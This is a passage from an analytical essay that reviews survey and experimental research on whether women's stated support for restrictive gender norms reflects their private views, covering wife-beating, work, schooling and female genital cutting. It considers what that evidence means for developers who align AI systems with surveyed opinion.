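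Strong faith does not always lead to support for restrictions, either. In *Support for feminism among highly religious Muslim citizens in the Arab region*, Glas and Spierings analysed surveys of 64,000 Muslims in the Middle East and North Africa and found that about one in five combined a strong attachment to Islam with support for feminism.

### What a bargaining woman's answer means

Suppose a Jordanian housewife with no income agrees that men should have more right to scarce jobs. She may be thinking that a job for her husband will feed her children, while hiring a woman she has never met might leave him without one. In that case, her answer reflects her circumstances rather than her approval of them. She may consider it unjust that her security depends on her husband's wage, and she might answer differently if she could earn a living herself.

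Her answer still deserves attention, because a government or a developer can learn from it what she would lose if the norm disappeared and nothing replaced it. But it does not support the fourth premise as the argument uses it. A woman can have excellent reasons for accepting the best deal available to her without giving an assistant any reason to recommend that deal to an unmarried engineer in Amman who has better alternatives.

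Kandiyoti's account also challenges the second premise, which gives most weight to women's views because women live with the consequences of the norms. Under classic patriarchy, a mother-in-law and her son's bride live with opposite consequences of the same rule. A survey of women counts both answers equally, and a developer who follows the majority may side with the mother-in-law against the bride.

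## Private views, survey answers and mistaken beliefs about what others think

A woman who supports a restrictive norm as part of a bargain has a reason to endorse it in a survey, whether or not she believes in it. Kandiyoti's account therefore casts doubt on the third premise, that surveys measure women's views accurately. A woman's private view of a norm may differ from her survey answer, and both may differ from what she believes other people think. Researchers have developed separate ways of measuring each of the three.

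### What women hear in the question

In a 2002 survey of six Bangladeshi villages, a very high proportion of women accepted husbands' violence (Schuler and Islam, *Women's acceptance of intimate partner violence within marriage in rural Bangladesh*, 2008). Yet some women there condemned the violence when researchers talked with them at length. To find out why, Schuler and colleagues used interviews and group discussions to study how villagers understood the standard survey questions (*Justification of intimate partner violence in rural Bangladesh*, 2011). One difficulty was that the questions give no reason why the wife went out or argued, and women hesitated over what to assume.

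Yount, Halim and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey Experiment of Women's Attitudes About Intimate Partner Violence Against Women*, tested how much this matters. They interviewed 496 women in private, again in six villages, and randomly assigned each to one of three wordings. Some heard the questions from Bangladesh's 2007 DHS, which leave the wife's motive unstated. Others heard that the wife had not meant to do wrong, and the rest heard that she had acted on purpose. The table gives the percentage of women in each group who thought hitting or beating the wife was justified.

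| What the wife does | Motive unstated (DHS wording) | Not on purpose | On purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes out without telling her husband | 46 | 8 | 48 |
| Neglects the children | 44 | 2 | 65 |
| Argues with him | 50 | 1 | 59 |
| Refuses to have sex with him | 37 | 1 | 38 |
| Disobeys elders in the family | 57 | 1 | 68 |
| At least one of these | 67 | 9 | 79 |

Hardly any women accepted a husband beating his wife when she had not meant to do wrong. With the DHS wording, acceptance was much closer to the level for a wife who acted on purpose, and almost the same for going out and refusing sex. Most women who heard it probably pictured a wife defying her husband.

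Women who say yes to the DHS questions have therefore agreed to something narrower than the headline figure suggests, though four in five still accepted beating for at least one deliberate act. If a developer tuned a model to the 44 per cent who accept beating a wife who neglects the children, the model might tell a mother who had been delayed at a clinic that her husband was entitled to hit her. Nearly all the women whose views the developer meant to follow would disagree.

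Question wording is not the only reason survey answers can differ from private views. In separate interviews, Yount and colleagues found that some women hid their disagreement because they saw no alternative to their circumstances. One asked the interviewer, "What should I tell you about my own opinions?", and said she could do nothing if her husband beat her for a mistake. Another said that a husband was right to beat his wife because society had arranged things that way, but when the interviewer asked for her own opinion, she said it was not right.

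The second woman took a question about values to be a question about local rules, as Baber suspected many women do. Still, the interviewer's follow-up may have influenced her. When a visitor asks again after hearing "yes", a villager has some reason to think that "yes" was the wrong answer.

Sato, Yount and Schuler (2015), in *Familial Power and Women's Contradictory Responses to Attitudinal Questions*, found that most of the women they studied in rural Bangladesh changed their answer at least once during the interview. They treat the changes as possible evidence that power within the family affects what women report. Some women may also have had no settled view to report. The order of the questions can also matter a little. Yount and colleagues asked half the women about their neighbours' views before asking about their own. Among women who heard about deliberate acts, those asked about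 their neighbours first accepted beating slightly more often for two of the five acts.

### How a list experiment works

A private interview hides a woman's answers from her neighbours but not from the interviewer, who may work for the government or seem to. A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without any of them revealing it, even to the interviewer.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many women in a district would want female genital cutting for a daughter. She interviews 200 women, split at random into two groups of 100. The women in one group see four cards: going to college, marrying early, working in the city and living close to home. Each says how many of these things she would want for her daughter, but not which ones, and the answers average 2.10. The women in the other group see the same four cards and a fifth for cutting, and their answers average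 2.35.

Because chance decided who saw which cards, the four ordinary cards should account for about 2.10 in both groups. The fifth card must have added the rest:

share who want cutting = 2.35 − 2.10 = 0.25, or 25 per cent

Only the women who want cutting add one to their count. The researcher still doesn't know which women they are, because a woman who says "three" may or may not have counted cutting.

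The method works only if women count honestly and the extra card does not change how they feel about the others. Researchers also have to choose the ordinary cards carefully, because a woman who wants all five things, or none, reveals her view of cutting. The Ethiopian study that used these cards included one thing researchers expected almost everyone to want (college), one they expected few to want (early marriage), and two that are hard to combine (working in the city and living close to home).

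The main drawback of list experiments is that their estimates are imprecise. If women's counts typically vary by about 0.7 around the average, the margin of error in this example is about 19 percentage points, so the true share could be between 6 and 44 per cent. If the researcher asked 100 women directly and 7 said yes, the margin would be only about 5 points. A list experiment would need roughly 1,500 women in each group to match that. Many real list experiments are much smaller, so their results for subgroups are often only weak evidence.

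### Which way direct answers err

*Indirect questioning method reveals hidden support for female genital cutting* (Gibson, Gurmu and colleagues, 2018), the study with the college and marriage cards, surveyed 1,620 adults in a rural Arsi Oromo community in south central Ethiopia. Ethiopia has banned cutting since 2004, and 98 per cent of the sample knew about the law. In earlier surveys of the community, the share of women who said they had been cut fell from 90 per cent in 2010 to under 20 per cent in 2015. Because cutting can't be undone, many women must have begun to conceal it.

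Women also under-reported their support for cutting. Only 7 per cent said directly that they would want it for a daughter or daughter-in-law, but the list experiment put the figure at about 27 per cent. In another Ethiopian list experiment, De Cao and Lutz (2018), in *Sensitive survey questions*, found that direct answers understated support by about 10 percentage points.

A direct survey can also mislead about who holds a view. When asked directly, 5 per cent of people in the Arsi Oromo sample who had been to school supported cutting, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not. In the list experiment, the figures were 24 and 19 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. School may have taught people what to say about cutting without changing what they thought of it, although most of them had attended for less than three years.

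In *Measuring Hidden Support for Physical Intimate Partner Violence* (2020), Gibson, Gurmu and colleagues asked 809 adults in the same part of Ethiopia whether it is acceptable for a husband to beat his wife sometimes. This time, people with little schooling appeared to hide their views. Among them, 16 per cent agreed when asked directly, compared with 40 per cent on the list. Among people with at least four years of schooling, the two figures were almost the same.

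Direct answers can also overstate support. For *What one thinks, what one says and what one does*, Bertelli, Calvo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,200 men in Bamako, the capital of Mali, where cutting is legal and very common. When asked directly, three-quarters said they wanted a daughter to be cut, but the list estimate was 54 per cent. The same men understated their acceptance of wife-beating. Mali has no law against that either, but public pressure against it has grown, which may be why some men were reluctant to admit it.

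| Respondents and view | Asked directly | Estimated from a list | Direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian women: want cutting for a daughter or daughter-in-law | 7% | 27% | understate support |
| Ethiopian men: the same | 8% | 19% | probably understate it |
| Ethiopian women: wife-beating is acceptable | 20% | 26% | difference may be chance |
| Ethiopian men: the same | 15% | 32% | difference may be chance |
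| Malian men: want a daughter cut | about 75% | 54% | overstate support |
| Malian men: a good wife has been cut | about 69% | 44% | overstate support |
| Malian men: beating is justified if a wife is disrespectful | about 33% | 43% | understate support |

Bertelli and colleagues suggest that the law influences whether people overstate or understate their support for cutting, since they found it overstated where cutting is legal, while the Ethiopian studies found it understated where cutting is banned. The two countries differ in many other ways, and the comparison is between men in a capital city and mostly rural people of both sexes. But the general point is plausible, because people shade their answers towards what they think the listener or the community approves of, and a ban or a campaign can change what that is.

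These list experiments offer little evidence that women privately reject restrictive norms. Gibson and colleagues considered whether Ethiopian women might overstate their tolerance of wife-beating, because 63 per cent of women and only 28 per cent of men had called it justifiable in the country's 2016 DHS. They found no sign of this, since the list estimate for women was slightly higher than their direct answers. But only about 80 people answered the direct question about wife-beating, so the study could have missed a moderate error. The pattern was similar for child marriage among girls and women in Bangladesh, where it is illegal. Only 2 per cent of the adolescent girls whom Asadullah, De Cao and colleagues surveyed accepted it when asked directly, and Bertelli and colleagues cite the study as a case of hidden support.

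The evidence that women overstate their support comes mainly from the Bangladeshi interviews. It is compatible with the list experiments because those took place where laws and campaigns opposed the practice, while the women interviewed lived among people who mostly accepted it. A developer therefore cannot correct survey figures by a fixed amount and would need a list experiment on the same question in the same place, and few exist.

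### Hiding a view and misjudging other people's

The Ethiopian women seem to have stated a preference other than their own because of social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran named this preference falsification. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately hold one view but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite.

A woman may lie to an interviewer about her own views or be mistaken about her neighbours' views. Either can happen without the other, but they often occur together. If everyone in a village privately dislikes a rule but praises it in public, each person hears only praise and may conclude that she is the only one with doubts, which gives her a stronger reason to keep quiet.

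To test for preference falsification, a researcher can offer respondents more privacy, as a list experiment does, and see whether their answers change. To test for pluralistic ignorance, she can ask people to guess what others think and compare the guesses with the others' private answers. She can then tell some people what share of the others privately hold the view and see whether they act differently.

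*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) compares Saudi men's private views on women's work with their beliefs about other men's views. By custom, a Saudi woman needed the approval of a male guardian, usually her husband or father, before she could take a job. In 2017 fewer than 15 per cent of women were in the labour force, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation*. The researchers privately asked 500 married men in Riyadh whether women should be able to work outside the home, and then how many other men like themselves they thought agreed. The great majority said yes, but substantially underestimated how many others agreed.

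The researchers then told a randomly chosen part of the group the true figure, and offered all the men a service that would help match their wives with jobs. Signing up had a cost, so it was stronger evidence of support than a polite answer. Men who had learned the true figure were more likely to sign up. Four months later, their wives were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home and to have been interviewed for one.

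The researchers chose at random whom to inform, so the information must have caused the difference. The effect on applications and interviews also makes it unlikely that the men were only trying to please the researchers. Support was very similar when the researchers used a method that better concealed each man's answer. This suggests that men had not exaggerated their own support, which would have made the gap between private and perceived support look too large.

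In a separate experiment in the same paper, the researchers worked with a local company that was recruiting and told randomly chosen women how much support there was for women working outside the home. This led the women to switch towards such work. Their choices evidently depended partly on what they thought other people would accept. However, these women were already looking for work, so the result does not show that Saudi women in general wanted to work and were holding back.

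*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a later survey of women and men at King Saud University in Riyadh. Both sexes largely repeated the pattern of underestimating support for women's work. But the pattern was markedly different on three questions about how a woman's job affects her family. People can therefore underestimate how many others support women's right to work and still judge correctly how many worry about the children.

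### Sixty countries

Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, looked for similar mistakes worldwide. They added questions to the Gallup World Poll, which surveys national samples, and collected 66,214 responses from 60 countries in 2020 and 2021. A random half of respondents said whether they agreed that women should have the freedom to work outside the home. The others said whether they agreed that governments and companies should give women priority when hiring leaders. Interviewers then asked each person to imagine 100 men and 100 women from the same country and guess how many of each would agree.

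Most women and most men in every country supported women's freedom to work. On average, 94 per cent of women and 88 per cent of men did, and women's support was lowest in Pakistan, at 68 per cent. People in every country underestimated this support overall. On average, their guesses were about 13 percentage points too low for women's support and 29 points too low for men's. In Tanzania and Turkey, more than 80 per cent of men supported this freedom, but people believed that only a minority of men did.

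The researchers attribute most of the pattern to two mistakes. One is overweighting the minority view, which means believing that an unpopular opinion is more common than it is. This could happen because journalists give both sides equal space, because a few people argue loudly, or because opinion has changed faster than people have noticed. The other is gender stereotyping, which means exaggerating how much men and women differ. A simplified version of their model combines the two:

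perceived support = S + a × (50 − S) + b × (S − T)

Here S is the true percentage of support among the sex whose views people are guessing, and T is the true percentage among the other sex. The number a measures how strongly people overweight the minority view, which pulls every guess towards 50, and b measures stereotyping, which pushes the guesses for men and women apart.

With a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, values picked for illustration, the formula comes close to the actual worldwide averages:

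- women: 94.4 − 22.2 + 9.3 = 81.5 (people actually guessed about 81)
- men: 88.2 − 19.1 − 9.3 = 59.8 (people actually guessed about 60)

The two mistakes partly cancel out when people guess about women, but both lower their guesses about men. The true gap between the sexes is 6 points, but people think it is about 22.

Bursztyn and colleagues also found false consensus, the tendency to overestimate how common one's own view is. Respondents on each side estimated their own view to be 7 to 15 points more common than the other side did. Because most people support the freedom to work, this mistake raises the average guess of support, but not by enough to outweigh the other two mistakes.

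The researchers tested whether respondents had misreported their own views to please the interviewer. They asked some respondents how many people "will say that they agree" and other respondents how many "will truly agree". The answers were almost identical. The test assumes that someone who misreports her own view would expect others to do the same. That seems doubtful in the situation that produces pluralistic ignorance, where a person knows that her own conformity is a pretence but believes that everyone else's is sincere. The indirect questions in Saudi Arabia are better evidence that people gave their real opinions.

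### What the mistakes say about women

These studies do not support the conclusion that women who endorse restrictive norms secretly reject them and would say so if they knew how many others felt the same.

Saudi husbands were more permissive than other husbands supposed. This matters because husbands could stop their wives from working, but it doesn't show whether the wives endorsed the custom. In the 60-country study, people underestimated men's support for women's freedom to work much more than they underestimated women's support. The same was true in the countries with the least equality between the sexes, where people's guesses were 27 points too low for men and 14 points too low for women. Even so, people believed that about four-fifths of women supported the freedom to work. They underestimated the size of the majority but recognized that it was one, so this was not pluralistic ignorance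 about women.

People can also make the opposite mistake about women. In the most equal countries, people overestimated the share of women who want priority in hiring for leadership jobs by 13 points, and in Poland by 33 points. A developer who relied on what people there believe about women would think women want a policy that most of them do not support.

Support for women's freedom to work is also a weak test of whether women reject restrictive norms. Nearly 89 per cent of Jordanian women agreed that women should have this freedom, but ten years earlier, most of those in Pew's 2010 survey had said that men have more right to scarce jobs. One woman could easily hold both views, believing that women should be free to work and that men should come first when jobs are scarce. To show pluralistic ignorance about giving men priority, a researcher would have to find that most Jordanian women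 privately reject the rule but believe that most others accept it. The 60-country study did not ask about that rule.

The Saudi result still matters for the advice a woman should get. Suppose a husband in Riyadh refuses to let his wife take a job because, he says, other men would look down on him. An assistant that accepted his account of local opinion might help enforce a norm that most of his neighbours do not support. It would help the wife more to give her the figures, which she could show him.

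### Where the finding stops: villages in Bangladesh

In *Intricate Dawn or Window for Rapid, Transformative Change?*, Iversen, Barooah and colleagues tested whether this optimistic lesson holds in rural Bangladesh. They interviewed a woman and a man in each of 903 households across 50 villages in the north-west. They asked each woman whether various things were acceptable for her, and each man whether they were acceptable for his wife, rather than asking about women's freedom in general. Participants then guessed the most common answer among other women and other men in the village, and could earn money for correct guesses.

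| Is it acceptable for her to ... | Women who approve | Men who approve |
|---|---|---|
| own or co-own a fish pond | 95% | 90% |
| seek healthcare without asking permission | 81% | 90% |
| visit female friends | 50% | 50% |
| work outside the home, for example in a garment factory | 45% | 41% |
| go to the market alone without asking permission | 34% | 28% |
| run a business outside the home | 32% | 27% |
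| sell fish in the local market | 21% | 17% |

These women's approval of work outside the home depends heavily on the details of the work, so no single figure would describe it. Working in a factory with other women is much more acceptable to them than standing alone in a market, perhaps because the market seems less safe or less respectable.

The villagers' mistakes about one another also differed from those in the 60-country study. Only 45 per cent of the women approved of working outside the home, but 63 per cent guessed that approval was the most common answer among other women. Iversen and colleagues explain this as false consensus. Women who approved wrongly thought that most others agreed with them, while women who disapproved judged their neighbours much more accurately.

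If that is right, publishing the true figures would not produce the kind of change that Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott saw in Riyadh, because women with the freer view would learn that they have fewer allies than they thought. Iversen and colleagues conclude that correcting beliefs would help little in these villages. They suggest gradually extending what people already accept, from visits to a clinic to visits to friends and then to the market.

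The 45 and 63 per cent figures are only roughly comparable, because the first is the share of women who approve and the second is the share who guessed that approval was the most common answer. Respondents had five options, from strongly agree to strongly disagree, so "agree" could be the most common answer even if fewer than half approved. In that case, some of the women who seem to have overestimated support guessed correctly. The main conclusion does not depend on this, since most women in these villages do not approve of a woman like themselves working outside the home, and the guesses do not suggest that these women think they are alone in that view.

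It is less clear that the village findings contradict the 60-country result. A woman may agree that women should have the freedom to work and still think it would be wrong for her to take a factory job. Nussbaum's work raised a problem in which a survey records a woman's wish for herself as support for a rule. The reverse could happen here, if a developer takes women's support for a general principle as a guide to what they want for themselves.

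Iversen and colleagues also used an earlier survey in which members of about 3,500 households in the same region answered similar questions in 2021 and 2023. Between those years, men's support for women's ownership of ponds rose from 52 to 64 per cent, while women's support for women working full-time in fish farming fell by more than ten points from 52 per cent. A developer who had tuned a model to the 2021 answers would have trained it to endorse full-time work as the majority view among women, but by 2023 that was no longer the majority view.

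## How women's answers change with jobs, schooling and media

Two rounds of a survey, like those in north-west Bangladesh, can show that women's answers have changed but not why. In an experiment, researchers could choose at random which women have their wages paid into their own bank accounts. If those women later answer differently from the rest, the payments probably caused the difference.

Experiments like this test the fourth premise, that women formed their views in a way that gives those views authority. Women's endorsement of a restrictive norm looks more like a conviction if it lasts after they gain money or schooling, and more like an adaptation to having few choices if it doesn't. Khader's definition of an inappropriately adaptive preference includes the expectation that a woman might change her mind under better conditions.

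Researchers usually measure changes in attitude in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's scores are spread. A woman who starts in the middle of her group and rises by 0.2 standard deviations overtakes about 8 per cent of the others.

### Wages in a woman's own account

In *On Her Own Account* (2021), Field, Pande and colleagues randomly varied whether women in rural India received a bank account, training in how to use it, and their public-sector wages paid into it rather than into their husband's account. Women who received all three did more paid work, in both public and private jobs, than women who received only the account. Three years later they were also more accepting of women's work, and their beliefs about what the community accepted had shifted too. The changes were concentrated in households with stronger norms against women working.

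The training taught women to use an account, so it is unlikely to have changed their view of women's work by persuasion. Like other evidence on earning power, this result is what we would expect from either a patriarchal bargain or an adaptive preference. Some of the borrowers Kabeer studied in Bangladesh instead used new income to withdraw from outside work. The kind of money may matter, because a loan can pay for staying at home, while a woman earns a wage only by going out to work.

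Some of the Indian women may have approved of women working all along. Field and colleagues also found that husbands expected less social disapproval for having a wife who works, which may have made it safer for these women to say so.

### More schooling

Friedman, Kremer and colleagues (2016), in *Education as Liberation?*, studied a scholarship competition in Busia, a poor rural district of western Kenya. In 2001 a Dutch charity ran the competition for sixth-grade girls in 34 randomly chosen primary schools, with 35 other schools as a comparison. Girls who scored in the top 15 per cent on the year-end exam won about $38 over two years. The competition raised test scores, even among girls with little chance of winning, and more girls went on to secondary school.

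Four to five years later, when the young women from the competition schools were 17 to 21, they were less likely to accept that men have a right to beat their wives and children. There was also evidence that their parents were less involved in choosing their husbands. The main results held among girls who had been unlikely to win, so the schooling itself probably mattered more than the prize.

These girls probably didn't get their new views from their teachers. Friedman and colleagues describe Kenyan schools as authoritarian, with teachers who commonly hit pupils, tolerate no challenge and teach by rote. An approved secondary-school textbook urged pupils to put the nation above tribe, yet the young women from the competition schools seemed to identify more strongly with their ethnic group. They also knew more about politics and were less satisfied with Kenyan democracy, but were no more likely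 to take part in it. Some evidence suggests they had become more willing to accept political violence.

Friedman and colleagues found that their experiment gave very different results from a simple comparison of more and less educated women. Girls who were less willing to accept authority apparently tended to get less schooling. If so, comparing educated with uneducated women in an ordinary survey may understate how far schooling leads women to reject restrictive norms.

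However, schooling does not always lead to a job. The Indian state of Haryana promised a lump sum to girls who stayed unmarried until 18. According to *What's the worth of a promise?*, which compares groups in several large surveys, the promise added about 0.7 years of schooling but had no effect on women's participation in the labour force.

### Classes about equality

Another programme in Haryana aimed to change opinions directly. Randomly chosen secondary schools held classroom discussions about gender equality for two years. *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes* (Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran, 2022) compared pupils at these schools with pupils at other schools. The sample had 8,212 girls and 6,597 boys, aged about 12 at the start.

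A few months after the classes ended, the pupils' attitudes were 0.18 standard deviations more egalitarian. At the other schools, 35.4 per cent of answers were restrictive, compared with 29.9 per cent among pupils who had taken the classes. The classes had therefore converted about 16 per cent of the restrictive answers:

(35.4 − 29.9) / 35.4 = 0.155

Girls and boys changed by similar amounts at first, although girls started out much more egalitarian. Two years later the effect was 0.22 standard deviations for boys and 0.11 for girls. Boys had also changed their behaviour more, for example by doing more housework. More girls walked to school alone, but they had no more say in decisions. Dhar and colleagues suggest that acting on a belief strengthens it, and that girls had fewer chances to act on theirs.

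The pupils may have learned which answers the interviewers wanted. The researchers had measured beforehand how prone each pupil was to give answers that made them look good, and the classes did not have larger effects on the pupils most prone to it. The girls also became more favourable to women's employment without thinking that their neighbours had, so they were not just repeating what they took to be local opinion. However, the classes did not change results on implicit association tests, which time how quickly people pair, say, women's faces with paid work.

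*Reshaping gender attitudes in India through schools* describes a follow-up when the participants were about 20. The classes' effect on attitudes had weakened but not vanished. Women who had taken the classes reported more personal autonomy than other women, but they had no more education, were no more likely to have a job and had married no later. The participants' younger siblings held more egalitarian views than other children, and the fathers of boys who had taken the classes held more egalitarian views than other fathers.

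### Cable television

Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, followed women in rural India for three years while cable television was spreading. When cable reached a village, women there became less accepting of wife-beating and less inclined to prefer sons, and reported more autonomy, compared with other women over the same period. These changes appeared within the year that cable arrived.

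Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, repeated the analysis with the same data and mostly reproduced the numbers, but drew weaker conclusions. Only 21 of the 180 villages surveyed got cable during those years, so it is hard to tell a small effect from chance. Something else may also have changed in the same villages at the same time.

The survey asked about six reasons for beating a wife. After cable arrived, acceptance fell by about 7 points for cooking badly, 5 for misusing household money and 4 for neglecting the children. It did not clearly change for disrespect, suspected infidelity or leaving home without telling the husband. On average, women accepted about 0.16 fewer of the six reasons. The share who rejected all six did not change. Vartanova and colleagues used this stricter measure for their worldwide figures.

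Even the result for household money is doubtful. Jensen and Oster said the question was about a wife whose family failed to provide the expected jewellery, but interviewers asked about a wife who took household money and misused it or spent it on herself. When Iversen and Palmer-Jones left the question out, the overall effect shrank by about a third and became only marginally significant.

Cable also had almost no effect on the 54 per cent of women in the survey with no education, even though 83 per cent of those with a set at home in cable villages watched at least once a week. The evidence that women gained freedom in daily life held up better. Women reported more freedom to go to the market and visit relatives, and were more likely to have money of their own.

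### Women in charge of the village

Since 1998, West Bengal has reserved the post of council head for a woman in a third of its village councils at each election, choosing the councils by a rule that is in effect random. For *Powerful Women* (2009), Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues surveyed 6,642 men and 6,568 women in 495 villages there. Each villager heard a recorded speech by a council leader and a short story about one. The wording was the same for everyone, but the leader was male for half the villagers and female for the other half.

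In villages whose councils had never been required to have a female head, men rated the female leader 0.054 standard deviations lower than the male leader. Men whose councils had been required to have a female head showed no such difference, even if she had since left office. Women in villages that had never had the requirement rated the female leader only 0.035 standard deviations lower, which could be chance, and having had a woman in charge made no clear difference to women's ratings.

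On an implicit association test, men who had lived under a female village head linked leadership with men less strongly than other men did. Women showed no such difference overall. Where a woman had become head for the first time in 2003, women linked leadership with men more strongly than women did in villages that had never reserved the post for a woman. This looks like a backlash, but only 357 women across all the villages had usable results. Where a woman had held the post twice, the link among women was if anything weaker than in the never-reserved villages.

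Beaman and colleagues offer three possible reasons why women changed so little. First, women took less part in local politics than men, and fewer of them knew the council head's name. Among men, attitudes changed mainly in those who knew it. Second, a woman in power may make other women's traditional roles seem less respected. Third, one person's behaviour may teach people less about a group when the group is their own. If the first reason is right, women's unchanged answers are poor evidence of conviction, because many women had hardly noticed the leader.

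Women's political behaviour nevertheless changed. In 2008, women won 18.5 per cent of open contests for council head where the post had been reserved for women for the previous ten years, compared with 11 per cent where it had never been reserved. Both sexes still said they felt warmer towards male leaders, and men's preference for them may have grown slightly.

### Where women's own views moved

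| What changed | Women's or girls' own views | What women or girls did | How long the change in views lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid into her own account, with training (Field and colleagues) | More accepting of women's work | More paid work | Still present after three years |
| A school scholarship competition (Friedman and colleagues) | Less accepting of wife-beating | More secondary schooling | Still present after four to five years |
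| Classes about equality (Dhar and colleagues) | More egalitarian | Moved about more freely, but no later gain in jobs or schooling | Girls' change smaller after two years, and weaker still for all after eight |
| Cable television (Iversen and Palmer-Jones) | Somewhat less accepting of beating, among educated women | More freedom to go out | Measured over three years only |
| A woman as council head (Beaman and colleagues) | No clear change | More women stood and won | No clear change to last |

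Controlling their own wages and spending more years at school changed women's own lives, and their views were still different three to five years later. Television and female leaders were mainly things women watched, and their effects were weak or limited to some women. The classes changed girls' opinions but not much else for them, and the effect weakened over time, though some of it remained after eight years. This pattern is only suggestive, because four of the five studies took place in India, the studies used different questions, and nobody tested the different changes on the same women.

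Behaviour can also change before women's views do, or without any change in their views. *Targeting men women or both to reduce child marriage* (2024) reports an experiment that randomly varied whether men, women or both took part in a programme that used entertainment to discourage child marriage. Reaching men reduced child marriage in their own households, while reaching women led to a lasting fall across the whole village. The researchers explain this with a model in which women are more hesitant than men to break with norms, and men and women pass on what they learn within their own circles. The women's hesitancy is an assumption that fits the results, which might have other explanations.

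In Haryana, about five in six restrictive answers remained after two years of classes designed to change them. The classes gave girls no new income or right to go to college, so the girls who kept their views had not yet had the chance to hold them under better conditions. This weakens any defense of the fourth premise that treats the unchanged answers as a sign of conviction. Like differences by class or caste, these averages also don't identify which women would change.

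### Adapted before or persuaded since

A woman in the bank-account experiment might once have thought that wives should stay at home, and think after three years of receiving her own wages that they may go out to work. A critic of the fourth premise will say that she held the old view because she had no money, but a defender can answer that she holds the new one because she has some. Elster's own example of an adaptive preference, a person who prefers city life in the city and country life in the country, fits both explanations, because if she adapted to staying at home, she may since have adapted to going out to work.

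The defender's case is weaker if he treats the old view as the one she reached by herself. *Intergenerational Transmission of Gender Attitudes* (Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran, 2016) found that children in the same Haryana schools were 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to hold a discriminatory view if a parent held it. Mothers influenced them more than fathers did, and classmates' opinions had a similar effect. A girl who took the classes moved from views shaped by her mother and classmates to views shaped by her mother, her classmates and a facilitator, so outside influence can't be a reason to discount only one set of views.

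Outside influence can also make women's views more restrictive. A religious movement could hold discussions about wifely obedience in the same classrooms for two years, and the girls' answers might shift by 0.18 standard deviations the other way. Phyllis Schlafly campaigned to persuade American women that they would lose from legal equality. The Kenyan result also complicates the assumption that better conditions always produce better opinions, because the schooling that made young women less tolerant of wife-beating may also have made them more tolerant of political violence. Calling the first change a correction and the second a distortion requires a judgment about violence that does not come from the experiment.

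### Telling a correction from mere influence

A change of view is more likely to be a correction if the person has learned something true and relevant. The clearest case is the men in West Bengal, who rated the same words lower when a woman said them. That is a mistake by almost any standard, and experience of female leaders removed it. Few restrictive norms rest on such a simple error. A girl in Haryana who says that college matters less for girls may be predicting that a degree will not get her a job, and the evidence on the state's cash promise suggests she could well be right. A class about equality would not make that prediction wrong, but employers could by hiring women with degrees.

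Changes in women's answers after their options widen are better evidence when nobody has told the women what to think. The bank accounts and the Kenyan scholarships come close to this, while the Haryana classes promoted new attitudes without widening options. But new options usually also change whom women spend time with. The Omani women who married outside the circle of their cousins may have become more egalitarian because they heard less from their relatives. A woman who takes a job also gains workmates, and she may adopt their opinions. Researchers could learn more from women who gain control of their wages but keep working in the same place with the same people.

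Having more options is also a reason to trust a woman's later view over her earlier one. Elster's test is whether a person is free both to do something and not to do it. A woman with her own wages can usually still stay at home, whereas a woman without them may have had no way to go out. This supports the later view only if the woman with wages really can stay at home. If her husband has come to count on her pay and would be angry if she stopped working, her approval of working wives could be as much an adjustment to necessity as her old opinion was.

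Elster also expects learning to last and adaptation to reverse when the options change back. Testing this would require seeing what happens to women's views after they lose a job or an account. The lasting effect of the bank accounts does not show whether women learned or adapted, because a woman who still receives her own wages has no reason to return to her old view in either case. The fading effect of the Haryana classes is more informative, since the girls went on to ordinary lives with no more schooling or work than their neighbours. Some of their old views may have returned because their circumstances had not changed. But part of the early narrowing between the groups occurred because the other pupils became more egalitarian faster than the participants did in the two years after the classes.

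Finally, researchers could ask the woman to compare her old and new opinions. She might say that the old one was a mistake, that it made sense when she had no money, or that she now says what people expect of an educated woman. The first answer suggests that she corrected an error, the second that the old opinion was a sensible response to poor options, and the third that she was merely influenced. Her answer is not conclusive, because people usually approve of their own conversions, and a girl who had attended classes in obedience might be just as grateful for them. It carries more weight when she has lived both ways and can still choose either. A woman who keeps her own bank account, tries paid work, gives it up without pressure and still thinks that wives belong at home gives strong evidence that the view is her own.

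## Female genital cutting: women's support and collective abandonment

Female genital cutting, the removal of part or all of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons, is irreversible, so a woman who has been cut cannot try both lives and compare them, as she could with paid work. In a few countries most women have been cut and most want the practice to continue. The political scientist Gerry Mackie nevertheless argues that many families cut their daughters only because stopping alone would put them at too great a disadvantage. If he is right, some supporters of cutting would gladly give it up if other families did too. That would make the fourth premise, that women formed their views in a way that gives those views authority, doubtful where cutting is most common.

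### Who is cut, and who wants it to go on

The World Health Organization (WHO) classifies cutting mainly by severity. Type I removes all or part of the clitoris or its hood, and type II also removes the inner labia. Type III (infibulation) closes the wound to leave only a small opening. More than 230 million girls and women live with the consequences of cutting, and about 4.5 million girls are at risk in 2026, according to UNICEF's *Over four million girls still risk female genital mutilation* (2026). The United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) reports that about a third of girls now undergo cutting in the countries with trend data, down from half three decades ago. It also reports that two-thirds of men and women want the practice to end.

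Mali is far from that average. In the DHS Program's *Enquête Démographique et de Santé au Mali 2023–2024*, 89 per cent of women aged 15 to 49 had undergone cutting. Among women, 80 per cent wanted the practice to continue and 17 per cent did not, while 72 per cent of men were in favour. Five years earlier, 75.8 per cent of women and 74.4 per cent of men had supported it, according to the FGM/C Research Initiative's *FGM/C in Mali* (2022). In Tanzania, by contrast, 98 per cent of women want cutting to stop, according to the French advocacy group Focus 2030, and fewer than one in ten have undergone it. About three-quarters of women in Guinea-Bissau want cutting to end, yet UNICEF's *Female Genital Mutilation in Guinea-Bissau* (2021) projects that half of girls will still undergo it in 2030.

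Women are sometimes more likely than men to want female genital cutting to continue, as in Guinea's 2016 survey (UNICEF 2019). M'mah Camara, a 19-year-old campaigner profiled in UNFPA's *Guinea 2025 Country Snapshot*, finds that mothers are hard to convince and that many fathers quietly oppose the practice, so her club tries to persuade fathers to influence their wives.

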